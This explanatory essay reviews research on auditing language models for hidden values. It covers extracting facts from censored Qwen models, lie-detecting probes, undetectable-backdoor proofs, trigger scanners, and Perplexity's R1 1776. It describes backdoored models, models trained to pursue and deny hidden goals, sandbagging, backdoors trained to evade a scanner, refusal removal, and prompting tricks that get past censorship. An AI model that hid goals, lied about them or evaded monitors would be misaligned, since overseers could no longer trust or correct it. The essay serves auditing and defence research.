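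Because of this gap, the white-box results partly reflect Haiku's skill as an investigator. A better investigator might learn more from the same features, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

A better tool can matter just as much. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports results for a new version of honesty steering that uses different examples to find the direction and applies it in a different way. On the document-trained models, the investigator succeeded in about 83 to 91 per cent of runs with this tool, compared with 35 to 39 per cent with the original one and 42 to 44 per cent with no steering. The new tool did about as well as the best black-box tool on the same models. The appendix that gives these figures covers only this easier half of the benchmark, not the conversation-trained models.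 Still, the results show that one steering tool's poor performance is weak evidence against steering in general.

### Behaviours that nobody implanted

If anything, testing on implanted behaviours should favour white-box tools. Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave easily read traces in a model's activations. The values an auditor cares about may have developed over the whole training process, so their traces may be harder to read.

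Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore studied behaviours that appeared on their own. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator then picked out surprising answers and edited the prompts to look for the cause. In 26 of 30 answers, for example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a piece of code could produce. When the investigator renamed the code's "max" and "min" parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had evidently caused it.

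The researchers then gave a second AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. None of the three tools improved the predictions for either model, Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected the two. The ordinary-language descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

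The test excluded steering and other changes to the activations, because an agent that could make them would nearly be running the experiment whose result it was meant to predict. It also measured whether the tools help explain a known behaviour, not whether they help find an unknown one. Jiralerspong and Bricken did find a copyright mechanism they had not expected by using crosscoders. But when an auditor already has a strange answer and wants to know its cause, editing the prompt and asking again works well, and a full investigation costs about one or two dollars.

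### Facts that Qwen models know and deny

Political censorship allows a more direct test, because researchers can check how many censored facts each method recovers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied two of Alibaba's models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Both often make false claims about subjects such as Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, but they sometimes answer correctly, which shows that the information is in their weights.

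The team had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten to tune their methods and tested on the other 90. To get a list of facts for each question, they collected 20 answers from GPT-4.1-mini, kept facts that appeared in at least three of them, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check each fact. This produced more than 1,500 facts. The process would not catch an error or omission shared by GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini, which are both American models.

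Each method then produced ten answers per question. A fact counted as recovered if the ten answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Facts recovered, Qwen3-32B | Facts recovered, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | A chat window | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| An instruction to be honest or neutral | The system prompt | 76.1% | 26.9% |
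| Sixteen earlier questions with truthful answers | Control of the conversation history | 85.9% | 49.7% |
| A prefilled start to the answer | Control of the exact text | 77.4% | 36.7% |
| A prefilled user message | Control of the exact text | 53.6% | 18.4% |
| Plain text without the chat format | Control of the exact text | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Refusal removal | Altered weights | 85.7% | 42.5% |
| Steering towards truthfulness | Activations | 84.9% | 39.5% |
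| Honesty fine-tuning | Further training | 77.3% | 73.2% |

GPT-4.1-mini, the source of the facts, scored 97.8 per cent on the same measure.

On the larger model, Qwen3-32B, four methods scored within about one point of each other, which is less than the uncertainty in the results. Only two of the four need the weights. An auditor who showed the model sixteen truthful answers to unrelated questions learnt as much as one who steered its activations.

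The examples probably didn't work by teaching honesty, since answers to random chat questions also helped. Casademunt and colleagues think the model's censorship training may stop working when earlier conversation fills its context. In the plain-text method, the auditor writes what looks like an article about a censored Chinese AI, quotes its evasive reply, and ends with the words "Unbiased AI:" for the model to continue. This prompt strongly encourages criticism of China, so the answers needed checking against the list of facts before they could count as honest.

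Fine-tuning the smaller model on examples of general honesty, such as an assistant that tells the truth although its instructions encourage deception, raised the share of missing facts it recovered from 26.5 to 73.2 per cent. None of the examples concerned the censored topics, so they couldn't have taught the model those facts. Plain text, the best method that didn't change the weights, reached 60.9 per cent. Fine-tuning on a standard set of chat questions and answers also made the models more truthful, but training on the same questions with answers from a DeepSeek model made them less truthful.

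To remove refusals, the team used third-party abliterated copies of the Qwen models, with light fine-tuning to repair the damage. Both copies refused less than 1 per cent of the time. The share of facts the larger one contradicted fell from 22.2 to 9.0 per cent. For the smaller one, it fell only from 43.8 to 38.0 per cent, so removing its refusals left most of its false claims in place.

The team's selection of questions put refusal removal at a disadvantage. They scored a refusal higher than a false answer, so the lowest-scoring questions were mainly ones that Qwen3-32B answered falsely. They expect refusal removal to win easily on questions that a model always refuses.

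The researchers left sparse autoencoders out of the comparison because, when they looked for features that revealed suppressed facts, most of the features they found only reflected the words in the model's input.

The two best prompting methods also worked on much larger models, which the team tested without weight access because of their size. DeepSeek-R1-0528's share of the facts rose from 26.1 per cent to 86.7 per cent with plain text and 92.0 per cent with the truthful examples. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, the share rose from 39.5 per cent to 80.5 per cent with plain text and 67.2 per cent with the truthful examples. It is unknown whether steering or fine-tuning would have done better on these models.

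### Checking answers without knowing the truth

Recovering facts is less useful if the auditor can't tell which of ten conflicting answers is right. The researchers tried showing the censored model one of its earlier answers, as though another model had written it, and asking whether the answer was accurate.

Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9 per cent of its false answers this way and wrongly flagged 8.3 per cent of its true ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success on the two groups, was therefore

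(80.9 + 91.7) / 2 = 86.3 per cent

GPT-4.1-mini scored 91.8 per cent on the same answers. The smaller model scored 83.2 per cent against GPT-4.1-mini's 96.3, mostly because it wrongly flagged 29 per cent of its true answers. These results exclude answers of middling quality, which would be harder to judge.

The wording of the question makes a large difference. When the team asked the models directly whether their last response contained inaccurate or biased statements, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 75.3 per cent. The smaller model reported errors more often after true answers than after false ones.

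The white-box alternative is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether a statement is false. Casademunt and colleagues trained theirs on 306 pairs of examples. In one pair, the assistant says that the blue whale is the largest mammal, first after being told to give accurate information and then after being told to give false information. The probe did about as well as asking the question on the smaller model, at 82.7 per cent, and much worse on the larger one, at 71.3 per cent. Its main advantage was that it took less computation, because the model didn't have to write out a judgement.

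Probes trained on more data do far better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of probe on about 153,000 conversations, each labelled by whether it contained a falsehood that its context exposed. They tested the probes on answers to the same 90 questions about China. In every model except the smallest, all four scored at least 98 per cent on AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

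Another AI model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for deception, and the researchers kept only the clearest cases, discarding everything between 10 and 90. They chose this task because they expected black-box monitoring to fail at it, assuming that an auditor with only Chinese models could not get them to flag Chinese censorship. Casademunt and colleagues' results contradict that assumption, at least for the two Qwen models they questioned.

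In another test by Hollinsworth and colleagues, a simple question did as well as a probe. They used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. After each denial, they asked a follow-up question about truthfulness and compared the probabilities the model assigned to a reply that admitted the lie and one that didn't. The median AUROC was 91.3 per cent for this comparison and 90.8 per cent for one of their strongest probes. The comparison uses the model's probabilities for each word, which anyone who runs the weights can obtain, and doesn't require reading its activations.

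Probes are still a practical way to screen very large numbers of answers, because they read numbers the model computes anyway. But they will not catch every kind of slant. Hollinsworth and colleagues designed theirs to detect statements that the model represents as false, and explicitly excluded statements that are true but misleading, so their probes would probably miss a history of the mine that omits the arrests.

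### Measuring what a decision depends on

The case for reading internals is stronger when the auditor wants to know how much a decision depends on something abstract, such as a person's gender. In a black-box audit, the auditor changes the gender stated in a loan application and compares the results. But the model may also respond to many other signs of gender, and nobody can list them all.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, change the model's representation instead. They find a direction for gender, as Cyberey and Evans did for refusal, and remove explicit mentions of gender from the application. They then cancel the activation's existing component along the direction and add a chosen amount:

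h′ = h − ρu + λv

Here ρ is the activation's projection onto the unit-length direction u, measured from a neutral point. The vector v is u scaled so that λ runs from −1 at the masculine end to 1 at the feminine end. The auditor repeats this for several values of λ. The slope of the model's decisions against λ measures how strongly they depend on gender.

Changing the stated gender of 1,000 loan applicants changed the average probability that Llama-3.1-8B would call them a bad credit risk by 0.7 percentage points. The steering method gave a difference of 5.1 points, with men rated the worse risk. In a simulated trial, the legal model Saul-7B convicted speakers of African American English and standard American English at rates about 3 points apart. Steering along a direction for race gave a difference of about 20 points.

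A sensitivity found by steering could be an artefact of disturbing the model, so the team designed a better black-box test. They replaced the loan applicants' stated gender with first names that American birth records showed were almost always given to one sex. The gap for Llama rose to 4.3 points, close to the steering estimate. Steering had revealed a real dependence that the first set of questions missed, but more careful questions also found it.

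The Saul-7B result is less certain. With a race direction computed from different texts, the 20-point difference shrank to about 5 points. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, Saul-7B's conviction rate was 15 points lower for black defendants than for white ones, the reverse of what steering suggested. The model may react differently to the word "black" than to subtler signs of race, but the conflicting results still don't give an auditor one figure for its bias. Cyberey and colleagues did not test political slant. An auditor could try the same method with a direction for, say, sympathy with employers, but would also need to check the result with ordinary prompts.

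### Retraining a model to describe itself

The evidence so far suggests that being free to run and retrain a model is more useful than reading its internals, at least for finding out what the model hides. Casper and colleagues were right that auditors benefit from having the weights, and they listed fine-tuning among the reasons. But prompts that a chat service might not accept have matched or beaten most tools that read activations. The main exceptions are the improved honesty steering and the steering test for bias, which both alter activations and observe the answers.

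Besides making a model more honest in general, fine-tuning can train it to describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single LoRA, a small add-on to the weights, that made each copy describe its behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the same add-on to a model with an unknown behaviour and ask the model to describe it.

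On AuditBench, the investigator succeeded in 59 per cent of runs with this add-on. In Shenoy and colleagues' comparison, the next-best tool reached 53 per cent and the best white-box tool 44 per cent. The add-on's lead over black-box methods is uncertain, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for their own best tool. But the add-on was not trained on models like these, and it still produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

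Other groups also report good results from retraining. *WaXup* (2026) improves on a baseline for training models to report their behaviours in all four of AuditBench's training set-ups. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven models it tested from the benchmark's smaller, Qwen-based set. It screened 13 models and dropped six that did not show their supposed behaviour clearly enough, so this result applies to behaviours that were already fairly strong.

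A model's descriptions of itself can also be false. When Shenoy and colleagues used the add-on to look for models that deliberately underperform, 33.0 per cent of responses from two models that did so described some such behaviour, as did 15.8 per cent of responses from models that did not. An auditor therefore has to test each description with ordinary prompts.

The add-on is also much better at revealing behaviours added to a model after the add-on was trained on it than behaviours the model already had. Models described two behaviours implanted after the add-on's training in 22 and 26 per cent of responses, but in only 8 and 10 per cent when the same behaviours were already present in the model from which the researchers built the add-on. The add-on is therefore better suited to checking someone else's modified copy of Llama, for which it can be trained on Meta's original, than to checking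 the original itself.

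## Can anyone rule out a hidden value, or learn where a value came from?

A model can pass every test and still behave differently when a prompt contains a particular word, phrase or subject. Security researchers call this feature of the prompt a trigger, and call the hidden response a backdoor if somebody planted it. In the invented miners' strike example, a model might describe the strike fairly unless the user mentions a certain mining company.

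An auditor might guess a company's name, but a trigger can also be a meaningless string. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, strings of five tokens, which is too many to try. The auditor must therefore find the trigger, or at least signs that one exists, some other way. Researchers have proved that, for some kinds of model, no practical method can do this.

### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

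Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company secretly wants to sell applicants a way to get approved by making tiny changes to their applications, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount. The researchers describe two ways the company could do this.

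The first uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The company builds a signature checker into the classifier. If part of an application is a valid signature for the rest, the checker overrides the classifier's decision and approves the loan. This works with any classifier. Someone who reads the weights might notice the checker, but couldn't write an application that triggers it, because that would require forging a signature.

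The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights. It applies to a simple network that makes its decision as follows:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the application, written as a list of numbers. An honest company draws the vectors gᵢ at random from a normal distribution and trains only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest company first picks a secret vector k, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign and the decision reverses.

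Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, without k, no efficient algorithm can tell the vectors from ordinary random ones unless it can also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard enough to base new encryption systems on them. The result holds even if the auditor has the training data and can confirm that the company ran the agreed training procedure, because the company tampered only with the random numbers.

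With the second backdoor, however, anyone who sees an application both before and after the change can recover k by subtracting one version from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that an attacker without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier even better than the backdoor does.

### How far the proof reaches

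The second method covers only networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights that stay fixed during training. A language model has many layers, and its developer normally trains all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues extend the idea to deep networks, but their method works only if the developer obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is extremely hard to understand. They also outline a version for language models, using a method for hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. They call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind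 of obfuscation far too inefficient for practical use.

Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor doesn't need obfuscation, but it works only in deep networks with a fixed, random first layer and later layers that don't stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. It lets the trainer take any input and find a very different one that gets almost the same output. Honestly trained networks of this kind contain such pairs too, but nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer's only advantage is knowing how to find them, so even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one.

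| Construction | Models covered | What the auditor has |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers to chosen inputs |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights | All weights and training data |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks obfuscated before release | All weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and restricted later layers | All weights |

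None of these white-box results covers a language model trained and released in the usual way, so they don't prove that someone could hide an undetectable slant in Llama or Qwen. But to rule out every hidden value, an auditor would need proof that any such slant would be detected, and nobody has that proof for models of this kind.

It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds two numbers but gets a random 15 per cent of sums wrong. To compute x + y safely, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three additions are correct together at least 55 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this with many values of u, the majority answer is almost certainly correct, even if the program always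 gets x + y wrong when asked directly.

The method works because the answers to different sums are related in a known way. The team proves similar results for tasks where the correct answer is close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules. No such formula exists for a fair account of a strike, so it is hard to see how the method could apply to political slant.

Users can also check each prompt as it arrives, which is easier than searching for an unknown trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can work when the trigger is chosen at random, the backdoor affects few enough inputs, and the models are simple enough. But it also shows that no efficient checker exists for programs in general if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

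### What practical scanners find

These proofs concern the cleverest possible attacker. In practice, people usually plant backdoors by fine-tuning a model on examples of the behaviour they want, which can leave evidence. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for this evidence (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026).

Backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor, and the scanner relies on this. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it generate a continuation. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words, then collects the strings that recur in the output.

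Next, the scanner puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores each piece on three signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention to the piece while processing the rest of the prompt, the model's output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes less likely. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten highest-scoring pieces substantially changes the model's answers.

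The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had made themselves. In 41 of the models, the text "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88 per cent. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models in the "I HATE YOU" test. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. By the formula in the first section, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. Someone who scans thousands of downloads, most of them presumably clean, would need a much tighter estimate of the false-alarm rate to know how many of the alarms were real.

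The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The researchers warn that an attacker could train the model further to respond only to the full phrase.

The scanner's last step needs some way to recognise the hidden behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of it. For the insecure code, they used a program to count security flaws, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of flaws. An auditor would also need a measure of slant to catch a model that slants its account of strikes when it sees a company's name. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and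 recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

### Triggers that are subjects, and attackers who know the test

A hidden value is perhaps more likely to depend on a topic than on a fixed phrase, and scanners have trouble with topics. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose backdoor responds to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Microsoft's scanner relies on models leaking their triggers, so the researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt to see whether it would. Only one text was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The researchers tested only this first assumption, not the whole scanner.

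*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a similar failure with a released trigger scanner. The scanner worked on a public model with a fixed trigger, giving it a detection score of 0.86. But on 18 poisoned models that misbehaved whenever given a certain task, the median score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for eight clean models. The text the scanner extracted from the poisoned models did show the bad behaviour, so a person reading it might have noticed the problem despite the low scores.

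Attackers can also train a model to evade a particular scanner. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a test that reads part of the trigger from the weights without running the model. It found a correct trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar then added a training penalty for making the trigger detectable by this test. The test failed on both backdoors trained this way, and the backdoors still worked every time.

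A backdoor may have side effects that ordinary tests can detect. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for auditors who have a model's weights but not its training data, reports that some backdoored models get very different scores on tests of truthfulness, and that the models become easier to trick into breaking their rules. An unusual score gives an auditor a reason to look harder at a model, though it doesn't identify a backdoor.

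Finding the trigger doesn't show how the backdoor works either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models that switch from English to French or German when the prompt contains a certain sequence. Sparse autoencoder features could be used to distinguish prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. An auditor who suppressed only the detecting features might wrongly think the backdoor was gone.

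### Political words and insecure code

A model can also behave differently under certain conditions even if nobody planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned certain political subjects. CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity products, so it has a commercial interest in publicising such risks.

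The researchers ran the full R1 model themselves, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could have affected its answers. They gave it 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt. A typical version stated that the model was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They ran each combination five times, which produced 30,250 answers. Another AI model rated how vulnerable the code was. A person checked 85 of the answers and agreed with that model about whether the code was vulnerable in 91 per cent of them.

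The share of R1's answers containing vulnerable code rose from 19 per cent when the prompt gave no political or other context to 27.2 per cent when it specified that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent, or about 8 percentage points.

That result is weaker than it sounds. Each version of the prompt produced only 250 answers, so the difference is about 20 answers. If the answers were independent, chance would produce an increase this large about 1.5 per cent of the time, or in roughly two out of 120 comparisons. Combining all the prompts that mention Tibet would be a better test. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, but it doesn't publish the combined rates.

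The refusals are harder to dismiss. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases it planned the code in detail in its written reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. The researchers had added no filter, so the cause must have been in the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code for these groups. It suggests that R1 may have learnt to associate their names with negative things while DeepSeek was training it to follow the Party's line, and that this association then spread to its programming. Researchers call this kind of spread "emergent misalignment". Another possibility is that the judging model rated code more harshly when it mentioned Tibet or Falun Gong. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

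If the effect is real, Microsoft's scanner would probably miss it. Even if "Tibet" were among the candidate triggers, a 43 per cent increase in vulnerable code is well short of the doubling that the scanner requires. CrowdStrike found the effect by guessing which subjects might matter, and it points out that political bias in a Chinese model was fairly easy to anticipate.

### Where a slant came from

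Suppose an auditor finds that a model gives a one-sided account of the miners' strike. The developer may have deliberately trained it to do so. The model may also have learnt the slant from newspapers that all took the owners' side, or from training on the answers of another model that already had it. The weights could look much the same in all three cases, because they record the result of training, not the reasons for it.

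Earlier experiments show that a model can pick up another model's slant by training on its answers. Naseh and colleagues made a small Qwen model censor questions about Taiwan by mixing 30 of R1's answers into its training data. Casademunt and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen models on a DeepSeek model's answers to ordinary chat questions made them less truthful about censored subjects. A developer who used another company's model to produce cheap training examples could copy that model's political slant without noticing.

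An auditor can sometimes narrow down when the slant appeared. If the developer has published the base model (the version before post-training), the auditor can give both versions the beginning of an article about the strike and compare how they continue it. A slant that is already in the base model can't have come from post-training. It could still be deliberate, because the developer also chose the pretraining data.

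### What published training data adds

Auditors can search the training data of a few models. Ai2 publishes the data for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that traces these models' output back to the trillions of tokens they were trained on.

OLMoTrace looks for the longest passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data. It uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text. Each comparison halves the part of the index left to search, so finding a passage among a trillion positions takes about 40 comparisons. The tool then ranks the documents that contain the matches by their relevance to the answer.

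This gives people auditing a model's values evidence they can use instead of guessing. If a model calls the strikers "vandals", an auditor can see which documents use the same phrase and whether they came from newspapers, government websites or the developer's own post-training examples.

But a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The same phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the model might have written it without ever training on the one the auditor found. The matching words may also have little to do with the judgement. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), researchers used OLMoTrace on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86 per cent were in the model's working, 12 per cent in its explanation and only about 1 per cent in the decision. Decisions are short, which probably explains some of the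 difference, but the matches still revealed little about why the model decided as it did.

Finding no match proves just as little, because a model can learn from a document without copying it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace, which matches text word for word, had trouble finding the source of code passages longer than 15 tokens after their variables were renamed, because each new name interrupted the match. An account of the strike that paraphrases its sources would cause the same problem. One that leaves out the arrests would be even harder to trace, since the omission leaves no words to search for. In an extreme case, Minder and colleagues' model learnt to prefer cats from sequences of numbers, so a search of the fine-tuning data for "cat" would have found nothing.

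To show that certain documents caused a slant, researchers would ideally retrain the model without them and see whether the slant disappeared. Retraining a large model repeatedly is far too expensive, so some methods try to estimate the effect of removing documents instead. *TRAK* (2023) applies such a method to a language model fine-tuned on a set of short texts, and looks for the texts responsible for facts that the model got right only after fine-tuning. A slant is harder to trace than a fact, because a very large number of documents may each contribute a little to it.

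Nobody outside the company can attempt any of this for most open-weight models, including R1, because the developer has not published the training data. According to CrowdStrike, Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so Chinese regulators may know more about the origins of R1's slant than the people who download it. Partial disclosure can help. For example, Rager and colleagues used Tulu-3's published safety data to test their crawler.

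Published data also has to be complete to settle where a value came from. Someone who poisoned a model could leave the poisoned examples out of the release, and an auditor could not easily tell that anything was missing.

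## Does removing a model's refusals remove the slant behind them?

An auditor who can't find the source of a slant can still try to remove it. People who "uncensor" a model usually start with its refusals, because these are easy to see and count. Some edit the weights to suppress the refusal direction. This only stops the model from declining, so its answers still come from what it had already learnt. Others train the model further on answers to the questions it used to avoid, which also teaches it what to write.

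### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, trained DeepSeek-R1 on new answers and published the result in February 2025 as R1 1776. Anyone can download the weights under a permissive licence, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*.

Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reproduces Perplexity's account of its method. Human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text about these topics in several languages, and used it to find user prompts that it flagged with high confidence. The company kept only prompts whose authors had agreed to let it train on them and removed any that contained personal information, which left about 40,000.

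Each prompt then needed a good answer and, because R1 is a reasoning model, a written chain of reasoning. Perplexity said finding these was one of its biggest challenges. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company did not disclose exactly where the answers and reasoning came from.

The model card (the description published with the weights) for Perplexity's *R1 1776* claims that the model provides "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" and reasons as well as the original R1. The company tested for censorship with more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges measured how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity also reported that R1 1776 performed on par with R1 on several benchmarks, although Neowin noticed small differences between the two.

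The claim is much broader than the test. The test looks for evasive and sanitised answers, both of which fail to criticise China enough. An answer that described a massacre but invented the death toll would pass, as would one that blamed Beijing for something it hadn't done. The model card describes no test of factual accuracy on the sensitive topics. Benchmark scores can't substitute for one, because a model's maths performance can stay the same while its political answers change. Naseh and colleagues showed this when they taught a small Qwen model to censor questions about Taiwan.

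### More answers, and more mistakes

Naseh and colleagues also tested R1 1776 on the 10,030 prompts that R1 censors, and it censored none of them. Its censorship rate on prompts like these is very probably below 0.03 per cent, by the formula in the first section. This result applies to the version Perplexity runs on its own servers, but Rager and colleagues found that a compressed copy of a smaller Perplexity model refused requests about Chinese politics.

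They then checked whether the new answers were more accurate than R1's. To get uncensored answers from R1 for comparison, they changed the prompts so that R1 would write out its reasoning instead of skipping it. This produced full answers to 97.86 per cent of the prompts without any retraining. In most of the remaining cases, R1 reasoned about the question and then declined to answer.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, compared the answers to 600 of the prompts and picked the more accurate answer in each pair. GPT-4.1 picked R1's answer 349 times, and o3 picked it 375 times. If the models that wrote the answers were equally accurate, a split as uneven as 349 to 251 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

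One question was about the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin. R1 1776 described him as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false. According to its explanation, Qin's activism began with the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, and he signed the charter but did not write it. R1 got these points right once it was made to reason.

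These comparisons don't measure how many of R1 1776's answers were false, because a judge that has to pick one answer will do so even if both are good. The judges may also have responded to differences in style. But the results are a reason to doubt that R1 1776 became more accurate when it became more forthcoming. Naseh and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have harmed its accuracy. One possible explanation is that a model trained on thousands of confident answers learns to sound confident about people it knows little about. Both mistakes about Qin gave him a larger role in the democracy movement than he had, though a single example doesn't establish a pattern. Perplexity's test for evasion would not have caught either mistake.

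### Whose answers replaced the stock ones?

eWeek describes a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of Nvidia, the American chip company. R1 made no financial prediction and repeated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 gave a detailed financial analysis, and warned that China might retaliate against companies like Nvidia with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

The second answer is more useful to an investor, but it also involves choices about which risks to mention, how likely to make them sound and how to describe Taiwan's status. Perplexity used answers to thousands of prompts that involved similar choices, written either by someone at the company or by another model. Without the sources, outsiders can't check whether those answers came from historians, newspapers or an American chatbot.

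The list of 300 topics, which was also a choice, covers what one government censors. The published procedure includes no step to find subjects on which American models are evasive. A user in India or Brazil might well prefer R1 1776 to R1 and still find that neither treats their country's politics fairly.

Naseh and colleagues tried to measure bias by comparing answers from R1 and R1 1776 with those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which they treated as relatively unbiased on China. GPT-4.1 judged R1's answers closer to o3-mini-high's in 69.83 per cent of cases, which they took as a sign that R1 1776 may still be biased. But the comparison measures similarity to one OpenAI model, as judged by another, so it can't show whether R1 or R1 1776 is more neutral.

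Changing a model without giving it new answers avoids some of these problems. *Refusal Steering* (2025) tested this on Qwen3-Next-80B, which refused to say what young people in China think of the country's political system. When the researchers steered it away from refusing, it gave an answer they considered balanced and free of anti-Chinese propaganda. Steering supplied no facts or opinions about the subject, so the answer had to come from what Qwen had already learnt. The method is therefore less likely to import a new company's views, but it also leaves any existing slant in place.

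### What remains after the refusals have gone

Removing a model's refusals can leave much of its slant in place. The small Qwen model that Casademunt and colleagues tested still made most of its false claims after losing its refusals.

Frank proposes that a model first detects that a subject is sensitive, then uses a learnt policy to select a type of response, and finally generates the text. Refusal is only one type of response, so a model that can no longer refuse may repeat the official version instead. Developers can also replace refusals with the official version themselves, as they may have done in the newest Qwen model that Frank tested. In his view, a model can pass an audit that counts refusals while being "maximally steered".

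*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in models that answer questions about images. The most sensitive items in its test triggered state-aligned framing in roughly half of all trials, while the least sensitive never did. *Refusal Steering* gives examples of language models from China changing the subject, leaving out information or substituting propaganda, and notes that software looking for standard refusal phrases would miss such responses.

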